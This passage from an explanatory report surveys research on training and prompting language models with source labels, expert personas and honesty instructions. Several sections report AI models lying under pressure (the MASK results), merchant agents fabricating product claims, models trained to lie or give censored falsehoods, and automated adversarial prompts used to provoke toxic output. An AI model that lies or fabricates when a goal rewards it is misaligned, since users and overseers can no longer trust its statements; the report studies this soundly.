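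The three tasks were to avoid offensive language, personal information and badly formatted Python code. A classifier estimated the probability that a sentence was "toxic", meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. A sentence counted as good only if that probability was at most about 0.0006. Separate programs counted personal details, such as names and phone numbers, and violations of PEP 8, a style guide for Python. A single personal detail or style violation made a segment bad.

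The models had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.3 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Text from the ordinary model had an average toxicity score of 0.0141, compared with 0.0011 for text from the conditionally trained model when it was asked for good text. The conditionally trained model's score was still falling when training ended.

This improvement is much larger than those in the earlier examples involving luck. Here the text alone determines the label, and the data contain plenty of acceptable sentences. A perfect predictor asked for good text would never write a sentence that scored above the threshold. The trained model's average score was about twice the threshold, probably because it learned imperfectly. The comparison is rough because the classifier scored whole samples of up to 128 tokens rather than single sentences.

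The result meets the lowest of the three standards, using the ordinary model as a proxy for the average source. No model could meet the two higher standards on this task, because many people never write anything offensive and a model cannot do better than that.

The same classifier labelled the training data and graded the results, so the experiment can't detect offensive text that the classifier misses, which is the weakness of labels that reward text for seeming inoffensive.

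Korbak and colleagues also had another language model write prompts to provoke bad behaviour, giving it the most successful prompts from each round as examples for the next. After ten rounds, the ordinary models still produced up to ten times as much toxic text and personal information as the conditionally trained ones. But the attacks kept getting more effective, with no sign of levelling off.

### Labels compared with filtering and later correction

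The effect on general ability depended on the task. The models that learned to avoid toxicity and personal information were slightly better than the ordinary model at predicting the last word of a passage, and after further training they came close to it on a set of language-understanding tasks. Their text was somewhat less varied.

The exception was code, where conditional training did worse than ordinary training on HumanEval, a set of programming problems checked by automatic tests. These tests check whether code works, so a model that writes neater code can still do worse on them.

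A simpler approach is to discard the bad data. Korbak and colleagues removed documents with low average scores and repeated the rest to keep the number of training tokens the same. Filtering was the best or second-best method for reducing unwanted text. It produced code with better style than conditional training did, and it was the only method to match ordinary training on HumanEval when the models had 100 attempts at each problem.

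Filtering lowered another measure of ability, how closely a model's predictions matched text from the much larger GPT-3. On personal information and code style, it scored worst of all the methods. The measure favours models trained in the same way as GPT-3, so a poor score need not mean that a model is less useful. Even so, discarding data had no clear advantage, and filtering out weak players' games similarly harmed a small chess model.

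Korbak and colleagues also tried giving segments with better scores more weight in training. This reduced unwanted text only slightly and made the models noticeably less capable.

Most developers first train a model on ordinary text, then correct its behaviour by *fine-tuning* it on further data. To imitate this, Korbak and colleagues took models that were 50% or 90% of the way through ordinary training and used the scores only for the rest of training. The table shows the result for personal information.

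| When the scores were used | Personal details per 1,000 characters |
|---|---|
| Throughout training | 1.3 |
| Last 50% of training | 1.8 |
| Last 10% of training | 2.3 |

The labels reduced toxicity and personal information more when the model was trained with them from the beginning. The models that learned to avoid personal information from the start were also harder to attack. It took ten rounds of hostile prompts to make them as bad as a fine-tuned model was after one.

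This comparison may be unfair to fine-tuning with labels, because a partly trained model has to learn what the new control tokens mean. Its behaviour and ability got worse over the first 100 million tokens of fine-tuning, and the shorter run had only about 330 million. The comparison also leaves out reinforcement learning, which most developers now use for this purpose. Korbak and colleagues tried it but excluded it because their results were not competitive. Their experiment is good evidence that labels work better when introduced early in training than late, but it doesn't show that labels can replace current methods.

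### Telling the model where a text came from

A developer may not need to judge the quality of texts to improve a model's competence. In an experiment in *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024), it was enough to mark which texts belonged together.

Allen-Zhu and Li generated biographies of invented people, with details such as birth dates and employers, and measured how much of this information a model stored. When each fact appeared 100 times in training, the model stored about one bit per parameter. They then filled seven eighths of the training text with junk biographies drawn from 100 million other people, most of whom appeared at most once. Each useful fact still appeared 100 times, but the model stored up to 20 times less useful information.

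Adding junk to the training data cut the amount of knowledge the model stored by a factor of 20, but only by a factor of two when the same special token came before every useful biography. On these figures, a model with 100 million parameters would store about 100 million bits without junk, 5 million with junk, and 50 million with junk and the token. With the token and 300 exposures to each fact, the model stored as much as it had from 100 exposures without junk. The model had no instructions about the token, so it must have learned from the data that the token marked useful text.

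The token helped the model learn more from its good sources. But every fact was already in the data, so a model could at best match the useful biographies on this test.

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tried a similar idea on real web pages. For the first 90% of training, they put the website's name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document. They left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. Their main model had 1.6 billion parameters and trained on 160 billion tokens.

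The model averaged 56.7% on ten tests of knowledge and common sense, compared with 55.7% for a model trained the ordinary way. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same average. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once, but they found improvements at four model sizes and on three collections of web text.

The improvement did not depend on the meaning of the website names. When Gao and colleagues replaced each name with a random string, the average was again 56.7%. The names seem to have helped by grouping related documents rather than by showing which ones were reliable.

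Meaningful names also let a user ask for a particular kind of source later by supplying its name. Gao and colleagues tested this with 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts, and Fact Monster, a trivia site. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the prompt contained no worked examples.

| Website named in the prompt | ARC-Easy (science) | ARC-Challenge (harder science) | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA (science) |
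|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 43.2 | 54.7 | 48.4 |
| boards.4chan.org | 66.7 | 41.1 | 53.6 | 47.8 |
| www.factmonster.com | 70.7 | 45.7 | 60.9 | 52.4 |

The same network answered more accurately when the prompt named a more reliable source. Even invented names helped slightly. With five worked examples in each prompt, adding names such as factquizmaster.com raised its average across ten tests from 56.7% to 57.2%, while the ordinary model gained only 0.1 points. The names may have helped so little because the worked examples already indicated what kind of text to expect.

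Asking for Wikipedia text also made toxic output several times less common than in the ordinary model's unprompted writing. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common human falsehoods, training with website names raised the score from 35.2% to 38.5%. Training an ordinary model on 50% more data raised it to 37.8%, so the gain is weak evidence that the names made the model more truthful.

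The Fact Monster result shows that a model can do better than its own unprompted answers, which in effect mix many sources. Gao and colleagues did not test the people who wrote the websites, so their experiments can't show whether the model was better than its best source.

### When the labels don't help

Other researchers have had mixed results. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, could not reproduce the gain from Gao and colleagues' exact method, perhaps because they used different data and tests. When they gave a model full web addresses for 90% of the text throughout training, it averaged 47.8% on nine tests when given five worked examples, compared with 46.7% for a model trained the ordinary way. Without worked examples, the two models scored almost the same.

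Quality labels had even less effect. The documents had scores of 3, 4 or 5 for educational value, and a model trained with these scores averaged 46.6%. Asking it for text with a score of 5 raised the average to only 47.0%, barely above the ordinary model.

The labels may have been too coarse. The developers of the data set had already removed everything below 3, so the model had only three levels to distinguish. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), Fan, Hashemi and colleagues repeated the experiment with scores to one decimal place. Their model averaged 47.3% without being asked for a high score and needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Combining the scores with web addresses gave no further gain by the end of training.

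Labels can also do harm. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) generated strings of symbols from 32 artificial grammars, each built by choosing one of two sets of rules at each of five levels. Half of the training strings had labels giving some or all of these choices.

At test time, each model received the beginning of a string without a label and had to complete the string grammatically. The table shows how often each model succeeded.

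| Symbols given | No labels in training | Three choices labelled | All five choices labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 7% | 0% |
| 10 | 83% | 88% | 74% |
| 25 | 82% | 88% | 83% |
| 50 | 83% | 86% | 82% |

When they had little text to go on, the models trained with detailed labels were much worse than the unlabelled model at inferring which grammar had produced it. Using simple classifiers, Higuchi and colleagues found that after five symbols, these models' internal states held almost no information about the grammar, while the unlabelled model's states did hold such information. The labelled models had presumably come to rely on the labels. Their predictions improved substantially when labels were supplied at test time as well.

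This agrees with Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi's finding that web addresses helped only with longer prompts. It also suggests that developers should check what a model does when the user forgets to include the label.

### Labels written by another model

The closest successor to conditional training for competence uses a language model as the judge. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a 30-billion-parameter model rate each document on writing style, expertise, educational value, factual accuracy and efficiency, then give an overall rating from "low" to "high" and a one- or two-sentence critique. They put either the overall rating or the critique before the document and trained as usual.

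They trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters from scratch, labelling only the selected maths and code in the training data. Its average over eight tests rose from 43.1% to 48.7%. Most of the improvement was in maths and code, including a rise from 35.8% to 50.2% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The score on one science test fell by two points.

The gain depended on including a quality label in the prompt. In a related experiment that began with a partly trained model, the model trained with labels did about as well as the one trained ordinarily when the prompt contained no label. Cui and colleagues allowed the same prefixes in the ordinary models' test prompts, so the wording of the prompt alone does not explain the difference. Critiques worked better than one-word ratings in a test on mixed data, averaging 55.7% against 53.1%, although maths results were inconsistent.

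The results are harder to interpret for models that had already trained on far more text. A 12-billion-parameter model scored 92.1% on GSM8K after training on 18 trillion tokens. Further training on a maths collection lowered that score, though by less with labels (to 87.5%) than without them (to 78.3%). In programming, further training with labels raised the HumanEval score from 59.0% to 70.0% but lowered the score on another programming test, MBPP, from 59.6% to 55.3%.

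These results show that a model can learn more from mixed data when the data has quality labels. They don't show that the model meets either of the higher standards, because they don't compare it with the people who wrote the documents. Some of the gain may also have come from the judge, a larger model than the one being trained, because the labels reflected its judgments of accuracy.

Mohri (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that large models with enough training benefit from poor data, even from documents whose words are in random order. Keeping only the highly rated documents, though perhaps easier than labeling, could therefore discard useful data. Mohri studied cases where developers have plenty of computing power but not enough text. The finding is consistent with Allen-Zhu and Li's result, since more training also made up for most of the harm in their experiment.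 A model that saw each useful fact 1,000 times amid the junk stored only 1.3 times less than one that saw it 100 times without junk.

*KoCo* (2026), which describes another way of labelling documents, argues that poor data is often information that lacks the right context. It treats labels as a way to keep such data usable and recommends combining them with filtering. It acknowledges that its labels speed up learning but cannot replace a larger model or more data.

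### Learning from a strong and a weak chatbot

*OpenChat* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest comparison between a model and its sources. The researchers fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter model on about 70,000 conversations that users shared online. GPT-4 wrote the answers in about 6,000 of them, and the weaker GPT-3.5 wrote the rest.

The names of the speakers in each conversation indicated which chatbot had answered. At use, the software always asked for an answer from GPT-4. Wang and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5's conversations one tenth of the weight in training. They derived the method from a standard formula in reinforcement learning:

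π*(y | x, c) ∝ π_c(y | x, c) × exp(r_c / β)

Here x is the question, y is the answer and c is the chatbot's name. π_c gives the probabilities of that chatbot's answers, r_c is the reward for its answers, and β controls how much the reward counts.

All of GPT-4's answers have the same reward, so the last factor is the same for each of them and cancels out. The ideal model therefore imitates GPT-4 when asked for a GPT-4 answer, whatever the weights are. In practice, the weights can make a network of limited size devote more of its capacity to the better conversations.

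The table shows how often each model's answers beat those of a reference model, averaged over three tests, with ties counting as half.

| Model | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.0% |
| GPT-4 | 89.3% |
| Trained on GPT-3.5's conversations only | 42.8% |
| Trained on GPT-4's conversations only | 64.5% |
| Trained on everything, without labels or weights | 52.7% |
| Trained on everything, with weights only | 60.5% |
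| Trained on everything, with labels only | 74.0% |
| Trained on everything, with labels and weights | 77.3% |

Without labels or weights, the 13-billion-parameter model did worse than either source, because a model that size could not fully imitate even GPT-3.5. Adding labels to the weighted version raised its win rate by about 17 points. The labelled and weighted model also beat the one trained only on GPT-4's conversations by 13 points, so including the weaker answers in training helped.

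Weighted by number of conversations, the sources score about 64% on average. The final model scored clearly higher, but remained 12 points below GPT-4, its best source. When Wang and colleagues asked the same model for GPT-3.5's answers, it performed substantially worse.

GPT-4 was the judge in all three tests and may have favoured answers like its own, so Wang and colleagues also ran comparisons with other judges. Even if the judges favoured GPT-4's style, the final model still lost to the source it was imitating.

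Other methods replace the name of the source with a score. Quark, which Lu and colleagues introduced in 2022, fine-tunes a model on text labelled with its reward level and then prompts the model with a high level. Cui and colleagues similarly applied their quality ratings to three sets of fine-tuning data, and the average scores rose from 36.5% to 37.7%, from 49.2% to 50.0%, and from 43.7% to 45.4%.

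These gains are smaller than in earlier training. Cui and colleagues attribute this to developers having already selected the fine-tuning examples carefully, so the examples differed less in quality. On the third set, they had the judge compare pairs of examples instead of rating each one separately, with each example compared seven times. This separated the examples better and raised the average to 46.1%.

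### From clean text to good conduct

Avoiding insults is only a small part of behaving well. A polite lie would pass Korbak and colleagues' toxicity test, and none of their three tasks measured honesty. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), describes alignment as a form of Bayesian inference, in which the developer starts with a model of what people write and updates it on evidence about what people want. A toxicity label is evidence about one such preference and provides little evidence about the others.

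Maini and colleagues' *Safety Pretraining* (2025) covers more kinds of conduct. According to Cui and colleagues, it combines filtering with harmfulness tags, examples of refusals, and harmful material placed in a new context. Because these changes are made together, better behaviour from a model trained this way would not show that the tags caused it.

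## Do prompts for expertise or honesty work?

The labels described in the last section work only if a developer has marked the training data. With a persona prompt, the user just writes "You are an experienced cardiologist" or "Be honest" before the question.

In tests on factual questions, telling a model that it is an expert has usually not made its answers more accurate, and has sometimes made them less accurate. Instructions to be honest work better. They can nearly eliminate some kinds of omission, but they are much less effective when the same prompt gives the model a reason to lie.

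How a prompt works depends on the model's training. A *base model* is trained only to predict text, so it treats the prompt as the start of a document and everything in it as evidence about who wrote the rest. An *assistant* is trained further to follow instructions and give answers that people approve of, so a persona in its prompt is also an instruction, though it may still be evidence about the source.

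A claim of honesty in the prompt can make a base model's output less honest. Suppose 80% of the writers on some subject are honest, and 2% of the honest writers and 6% of the dishonest ones assure readers that they are telling the truth. Honest writers then produced only 57% of the documents that contain this assurance, so adding it to the prompt lowers the chance that a perfect predictor will write as an honest writer would from 80% to 57%. An assistant that has learned to obey "be honest" avoids this problem, but other instructions in the prompt may conflict with the instruction to be honest.

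### Expert personas on factual questions

*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested 162 personas on nine assistant models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The personas included occupations, such as lawyer and software engineer, and relationships, such as mother and friend. The 2,410 questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic and professional subjects.

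Some prompts described the model ("You are a lawyer") and others described its audience ("You are talking to a lawyer"). The control prompt contained only the question. No persona did significantly better than the control. Most made no measurable difference, and some lowered accuracy. Larger models were no more sensitive to personas than smaller ones.

A lawyer persona did better on legal questions than a doctor persona, but matching the persona to the subject gave an average advantage of only 0.4 percentage points, or about ten of the 2,410 questions. Prompts that named the listener did slightly better than prompts that named the speaker, which is hard to explain if personas work by making the model predict an expert author.

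When Zheng and colleagues picked the best persona for each question after seeing the results, accuracy rose substantially. Chance could produce such a gain even if no persona helped the model use more of its knowledge. If each of the 162 personas independently had only a 5% chance of producing the right answer, at least one would succeed on almost every question. A real effect should be predictable, but most of their methods for choosing a persona in advance barely beat a random choice. They conclude that the effect of a persona may be largely random.

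### A manual for each profession

Those personas were only a few words long, and the models are now old. Kassis (2026), in *Scientific Agents*, tested much longer descriptions on Gemini 3.8 Flash. Kassis works at K-Dense, a company that publishes profiles of 503 scientific and engineering professions. A typical profile is about 2,500 words long and covers the profession's workflows, tools, common mistakes and reporting standards.

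The model answered 4,488 science questions from nine sets under each of five system prompts (instructions that come before the user's message), and its answers were graded by fixed rules. The baseline prompt was "You are a helpful assistant." The table shows how much the other prompts changed average accuracy from that baseline. The first three figures were calculated by subtraction from the differences Kassis reports.

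| System prompt | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| One sentence naming the matching profession | −0.1 |
| General guide to scientific rigour | +0.3 |
| Full profile of an unrelated profession | −0.3 |
| Full profile of the matching profession | −0.6 |

The 95% interval for the matching profile runs from −1.5 to +0.2, so the profile may have had no effect, but a large benefit is very unlikely. The profile also cost 2.2 to 4.5 times as much per answer as the baseline. The company that publishes the profiles had an interest in the opposite result, so bias is an unlikely explanation.

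The profile lowered performance more when the model worked as an agent, using software tools to solve 60 bioinformatics problems. Over three runs, the model solved 56.7% with the baseline prompt and 46.7% with a bioinformatician's profile. Much of the difference came from running out of time or tokens, which happened in 88 of 180 attempts with the profile and 61 without it. The software sent the whole profile again at every turn, which used up the token allowance.

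In the first run, the attempts that finished within the limits succeeded 87.9% of the time with the profile and 87.8% without it. The prompt affects which attempts finish, so this doesn't prove that the model reasoned equally well in both conditions. The study also tested only one model, and only on questions with definite answers. A profile might still help with open-ended work, such as designing an experiment.

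### Better manner, worse answers

Personas have clearer effects on style. Hu, Rostami and Thomason tested 12 personas on six models in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026). Accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest expert descriptions and 66.3% with the longest.

On MT-Bench, where a language model scores open-ended answers out of 10, long expert personas raised scores for extracting information by 0.65, for science by 0.60 and for reasoning by 0.40. They also improved writing and role-play, but lowered scores for coding by 0.65, for humanities by 0.20 and for maths by 0.10. In one example, the model correctly gave the probability that two dice total at least 3 as 35/36 without a persona, but miscounted the outcomes when given a mathematician persona.

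Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to when a model learns each ability. It learns facts from prediction training, and it learns format, tone and refusals from later assistant training. A persona is an instruction, so it strengthens what assistant training taught and may interfere with recalling facts. The theory fits MMLU well. It fits MT-Bench less well, because the researchers have to class maths as an ability from prediction training and reasoning as one from assistant training, and they seem to have sorted the categories after seeing the scores.

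The science gain may come mostly from formatting. According to Hu and colleagues, the science persona added no facts but led the model to use a structured format that the judge preferred. A score that rewards format has the same weakness as the labels that rewarded jargon and flattery.

A "Safety Monitor" persona also raised the share of harmful requests that a model refused, from 53.2% to 70.9% on the JailbreakBench test. A shorter version of the persona achieved about half that gain. This doesn't prove better judgement, since a model that refused everything would score 100%.

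Two models retrained on another model's reasoning had a refusal rate of 0% with every persona. The retraining data contained no safety examples, and Hu and colleagues say the retraining destroyed the original models' tendency to refuse. The persona could strengthen that tendency only in a model that still had it.

In the same retrained models, almost any persona improved performance in reasoning, coding and science, and an expert persona that matched the task had little or no advantage over an unrelated one. The gains may have come more from the extra text than from the expertise it described.

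Other studies differ on the average effect of expert personas but also found side effects. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared prompts on 1,140 open-ended questions covering 38 expert roles. Prompts without a persona did better on conceptual and explanatory questions in finance, law, science and technology, where readers need a short explanation in plain language. *Principled Personas* (2025) had more favourable results, with expert personas often helping or making no difference and occasionally doing harm. But adding an irrelevant detail to the persona, such as a name or a colour, frequently lowered performance, even in the largest models.

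### Why an assistant gains so little

Naming a source can help a base model more. In the example from the last section, putting the name of a trivia website before the questions raised a base model's score on a common-sense test by six points.

One likely reason for the difference is that an assistant's later training has already selected for accurate answers. The default prompt then gets close to the model's best answers, and "you are an expert" adds little information. Similarly, Karvonen's "high skill" vector helped a chess model mainly when random opening moves had led it to predict the moves of weak players.

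If this is right, an expert persona should help an assistant most when something else in the conversation suggests a poor source. Zheng, Kassis, Hu and their colleagues did not test that, and none gave the same personas to both a base model and the assistant made from it. They also compared each model only with itself, so their results can't show whether a persona lifts a model above any human source.

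### Falsehoods that people repeat

Prompts for honesty face a different problem, because many people sincerely write false things. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) built the TruthfulQA test around questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, such as the belief that blood type affects personality. When a model gives such an answer because it is common in the training data, they call it an *imitative falsehood*. Models that predict the data better can give more of these answers, and in their tests larger models were generally less truthful.

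TruthfulQA tested GPT-3 with different prompts. A "helpful" prompt that asked for careful answers and warned against common myths made the model more truthful, while a "harmful" prompt that asked for answers reinforcing misconceptions made it less truthful. With the helpful prompt, the largest GPT-3 model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. The test counted "I have no comment" as truthful, so a model could improve its score by declining to answer.

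GPT-3 was a base model, so these prompts worked mainly as evidence about what kind of text to expect. The test cannot measure honesty in the sense used in this report's first section, because a model that has learned a misconception but not the truth would repeat the misconception without being dishonest.

### A shared persona for truthful writers

No single source is right about everything, so it isn't obvious how a base model could respond to a general request for truth. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggest that truthful sources resemble one another. A public health agency and a serious newspaper cover different subjects, but both write formally and agree on many facts. A predictor could learn to recognise this group, which Joshi and colleagues call a truthful *persona*, and then expect its members to be right on new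 subjects too.

They tested this first on Alpaca, a small model trained to follow instructions. They gave it TruthfulQA questions and trained a simple classifier to predict, from the model's internal state before it began to answer, whether the answer would be truthful. The classifier was right up to about 70% of the time. It did no better than chance while the model was processing the general instruction that came before every question, and improved as the model processed more of the question.

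This result fits the hypothesis, but it has other possible explanations. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may have detected questions that contain a false assumption. Such questions could be hard for the model even if it does not infer an untruthful author.

They then trained Alpaca on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions and tested it on others about unrelated facts. They trained another copy on false answers, and two more on ordinary question-and-answer collections to check whether practice in answering questions was enough. The table shows the percentage of answers the researchers judged truthful.

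| Training | Unseen TruthfulQA questions | A separate set of misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| True answers | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| False answers | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| MS MARCO (search questions) | 21.3 | 49.2 |

Training on true answers nearly doubled truthfulness on new TruthfulQA questions, although the training examples didn't contain the facts needed to answer them. It also worked on categories of question left out of training. A prompt can have some of the same effect without any training. Showing the model 20 true examples helped substantially, while 10 did not.

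In the second column, which covers misconceptions from another source, the gain from true answers was about five points, well within the margin of error of more than ten. Only the harm from false answers clearly carried over to this test. Joshi and colleagues point out that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, so the model may partly have learned to reject whatever the question assumes.

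#### The arithmetic test

To find out whether such a persona depends on the training data, Joshi and colleagues built an artificial dataset of equations. Each equation starts with the name of its source and uses an invented operator. Every operator has a true meaning and a false one. If the true meaning is addition and the false one is subtraction, a truthful source usually writes 5 for the numbers 3 and 2, and an untruthful source usually writes 1. A truthful source uses the true meaning at least 80% of the time, and an untruthful one at most 20%.

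In one version of the data, two sources were truthful about all four operators and a third was untruthful about all four. Four more sources appeared with only three of the operators. The researchers trained a small network on these equations, then tested how it continued equations from these four sources with the missing operator.

The network predicted true answers for the source that had been truthful about the other three operators, and false answers for the source that had been untruthful about them. This clear pattern disappeared in a second version, where the three fully observed sources were each truthful about only two operators, with little overlap. The network even predicted false answers for the most truthful of the partly observed sources, because the source that most resembled it was wrong about the missing operator.

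The network seems to have generalised from similarities between sources, regardless of whether they were accurate. The researchers chose at random which meaning of each operator to call true, so the network could have learned a group of sources that shared the false meanings just as easily. If reputable writers all share a misconception, a model prompted to write as one of them will repeat it.

Before the network gave its answer, simple classifiers could read both the true answer and the false one from its internal state, usually with more than 90% accuracy, whether or not the named source was truthful. The network apparently computed both answers and then selected the one that suited the source, so a prompt for truth might change which answer it selects. Maia-2 similarly kept information about threats on the board while predicting that a weak player would miss them.

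#### What would count against the hypothesis

If one persona controls truthfulness on every subject, training a model on falsehoods about one subject should make it less truthful about others. The blog post *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* tested this by training mid-sized models on their own plausible but false reasoning. The effects on other subjects were usually almost the same as those of training on true reasoning. Even training on statements that contradicted facts a model had learned made it only slightly more dishonest about unrelated subjects.

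This seems to conflict with the large drop that false answers caused in Alpaca. The kind of falsehood may explain the difference. TruthfulQA's false answers are myths and conspiracy theories, which a recognisable type of person writes, whereas a model's own plausible mistakes aren't typical of any particular type of person. If so, language models may learn to recognise gullible or careless writers without having a general setting for honesty.

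The hypothesis also predicts failure on subjects where nobody in the data has written the truth, because the model would have no truthful answer to attribute to the persona. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say they don't know which features define the persona. If those features are superficial, such as formal style, a formal and well-written lie would evoke the persona as easily as the truth would.

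### Separating lies from mistakes

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues designed a test that a model cannot pass just by knowing more. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) defines a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model believes, made to get somebody to accept it. For each of 1,500 examples, the researchers gave the model a "pressure prompt" in which a false statement would serve some purpose, then asked about the same fact several times without pressure. If the answers given without pressure agreed with one another, the researchers took them as the model's belief. The statement made under pressure counted as a lie if it contradicted that belief, even if the belief was wrong.

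The pressure prompts give the model an aim that conflicts with honesty. As *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) summarises them, some are requests for invented statistics or disinformation. Others give the model private facts and encourage it to tell the user a different story, or have it continue a draft that already contains falsehoods. In effect, they prompt the model to take on the persona of a dishonest source.

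The leading models of early 2025 often lied. Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. No model was plainly honest in more than 46% of cases, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet must have evaded the question or shown no consistent belief more than a quarter of the time. The main score, which is 1 minus the rate of lying, doesn't penalise evasion.

Ren and colleagues also compared 27 models by the computing power used to train them. Accuracy rose strongly with computing power (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). Larger models now score better on TruthfulQA, reversing the earlier trend, and these correlations suggest that much of the improvement comes from greater knowledge. Since developers train their models differently, the negative correlation doesn't show that size itself makes a model dishonest.

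When the researchers asked them afterwards, the models often admitted that they had lied. Adjusting a model's internal state towards honesty, much as Karvonen adjusted a chess model's skill, reduced lying but did not eliminate it.

### "Be honest", with and without pressure

A plain instruction can have a large effect when nothing in the prompt opposes it. In an experiment in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026), a model had to answer from a log that was missing some data because a call to an outside tool was still pending. Without special instructions, the model didn't mention the problem for 73 of 100 logs. With "Be honest" in the prompt, that number fell to 9, and in most of the other cases the model added a caveat.

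When the researchers gave the model matching logs with no missing data, it never claimed that anything was missing, so the instruction did not simply make it hedge everything. Requiring the model to fill in a structured record alongside its answer left omissions at 70 and 78 for the two forms tested. The experiment repeated an earlier one by Huang and colleagues, in which "Be honest" cut GPT-5.5's omissions from 59% to 2%.

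In these cases the model had the relevant information and no strong reason to hide it. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added such a reason by having four language models compete as merchants writing product listings in a simulated market. The merchants received only some of each product's true features. The researchers measured fabrication as the share of a merchant's added claims that the full product record did not support, so a correct guess did not count as fabrication.

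One experiment tested six wordings of an honesty instruction, including a polite request, a strict order, an ethical appeal and a checklist for verifying claims. Each appeared alongside one of two kinds of competitive pressure.

| Pressure in the prompt | Fabrication without an honesty instruction | Fabrication with one |
|---|---|---|
| Win at all costs | 82–99% | 43–93% |
| Match your rivals | 65–88% | 52–83% |

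The ranges cover all four models and, in the last column, all six wordings. The appeal to ethics made little difference. Only a warning that fabrication would damage the merchant's reputation helped much. When the models were under pressure to win, this warning lowered the share of added claims that were false to 48% for GPT-4.1-mini and 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the share stayed at 72% for Llama 3.3 and 81% for Gemma 3.

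A reminder given after a setback worked better. After any round in which a merchant's reputation score fell, software added a note telling the merchant to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider what might have hurt them. The note did not mention honesty. Keeping it in the prompt for the rest of the run cut fabrication by about 60 percentage points in the two models that fabricated most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two. A general note given at the same moments had almost no effect.

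The researchers take this as evidence that the models respond to self-interest, but they also report that a note spelling out the honesty rule made merchants honest even when lying carried no penalty. The six original instructions may therefore have been weak as much because of their place in the prompt as because of their moral content. These models are also older and mostly smaller than GPT-5.5, so pressure alone doesn't explain the contrast with Huang and colleagues' result.

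### Models that have learned to deceive

Training can push a model towards falsehood more strongly than any prompt can. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers tested ways to get honest answers in five settings where models say things they believe to be false. According to a summary, *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, simple methods worked best. Further training on general examples of honesty raised the rate of honest answers from 27% to 65%. But this required changing the model, and about a third of the answers were still not honest.

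The models could usually recognise their own lies when the researchers asked about them separately. Their self-assessments scored 0.82 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This suggests that the truth was available inside the models but the request for an answer failed to bring it out.

Results like these depend on whether the models believed the opposite of what they said. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving found that models trained to lie for research often don't hold that opposite belief. If training changed a model's belief, its false answer is a mistake, and a method that corrects it improves the model's knowledge without affecting its honesty.

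Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied a real-world case, the censorship that Chinese developers train into their models. The Qwen3 models often give false answers about politically sensitive subjects such as the Tiananmen protests or Falun Gong. They occasionally answer the same questions correctly, which shows that they have the information.

Adding worked examples of questions and answers to the prompt made these models more truthful, and so did leaving out the *chat template*, the formatting that separates the user's words from the assistant's. Neither change removed all the falsehoods. Without the template, an assistant behaves more like a base model continuing a document. The template is evidence about who is speaking, and here it indicated a speaker who had learned to give the censored answer. The developers' training seems to have tied the false answers partly to the assistant's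 role, leaving what the models learned from ordinary text easier to elicit outside that role.

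## Does good conduct last once the model's own errors are in the text?

A prompt for expertise or honesty usually appears once, at the start. Everything the model writes afterwards, including its mistakes, becomes context for the next word. A predictor that infers from the text what kind of writer produced it may therefore treat its own mistakes as evidence that the writer is careless.

Models perform worse on code, sums and mathematics after earlier errors in the text. This happens in larger models too, and reasoning before answering prevents it in some tasks but not in others. Chatbots can also drift from their usual manner in long conversations, but that seems to depend more on what the user writes than on the model's earlier mistakes.

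### How one mistake leads to another

Suppose a prompt makes it 90% likely that the writer is careful and gets 10% of statements wrong. Otherwise the writer is careless and gets 50% wrong. After one error, Bayes' rule gives

P(careful | error) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 64%

| Errors in a row | Probability that the writer is careful | Chance that the next statement is wrong |
|---|---|---|
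| 0 | 90% | 14% |
| 1 | 64% | 24% |
| 2 | 26% | 39% |
| 3 | 7% | 47% |

Each error divides the odds that the writer is careful by 5, while each correct statement multiplies them by only 1.8, so it takes three correct statements to make up for one error.

As in the first section's example, a perfect predictor would still match the average error rate in the data, which is 14% here.

Because of its own limits, a real model also makes mistakes that its sources would not, and these count as evidence of carelessness. In this example, the odds that the writer is careful fall in the long run if more than about 27% of statements are wrong. A model that starts out imitating the careful writer but gets 30% of its statements wrong will end up imitating the careless one. Karvonen's chess model seems to have made a similar inference from random opening moves, which it hadn't chosen.

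### Why a model's own actions are not evidence

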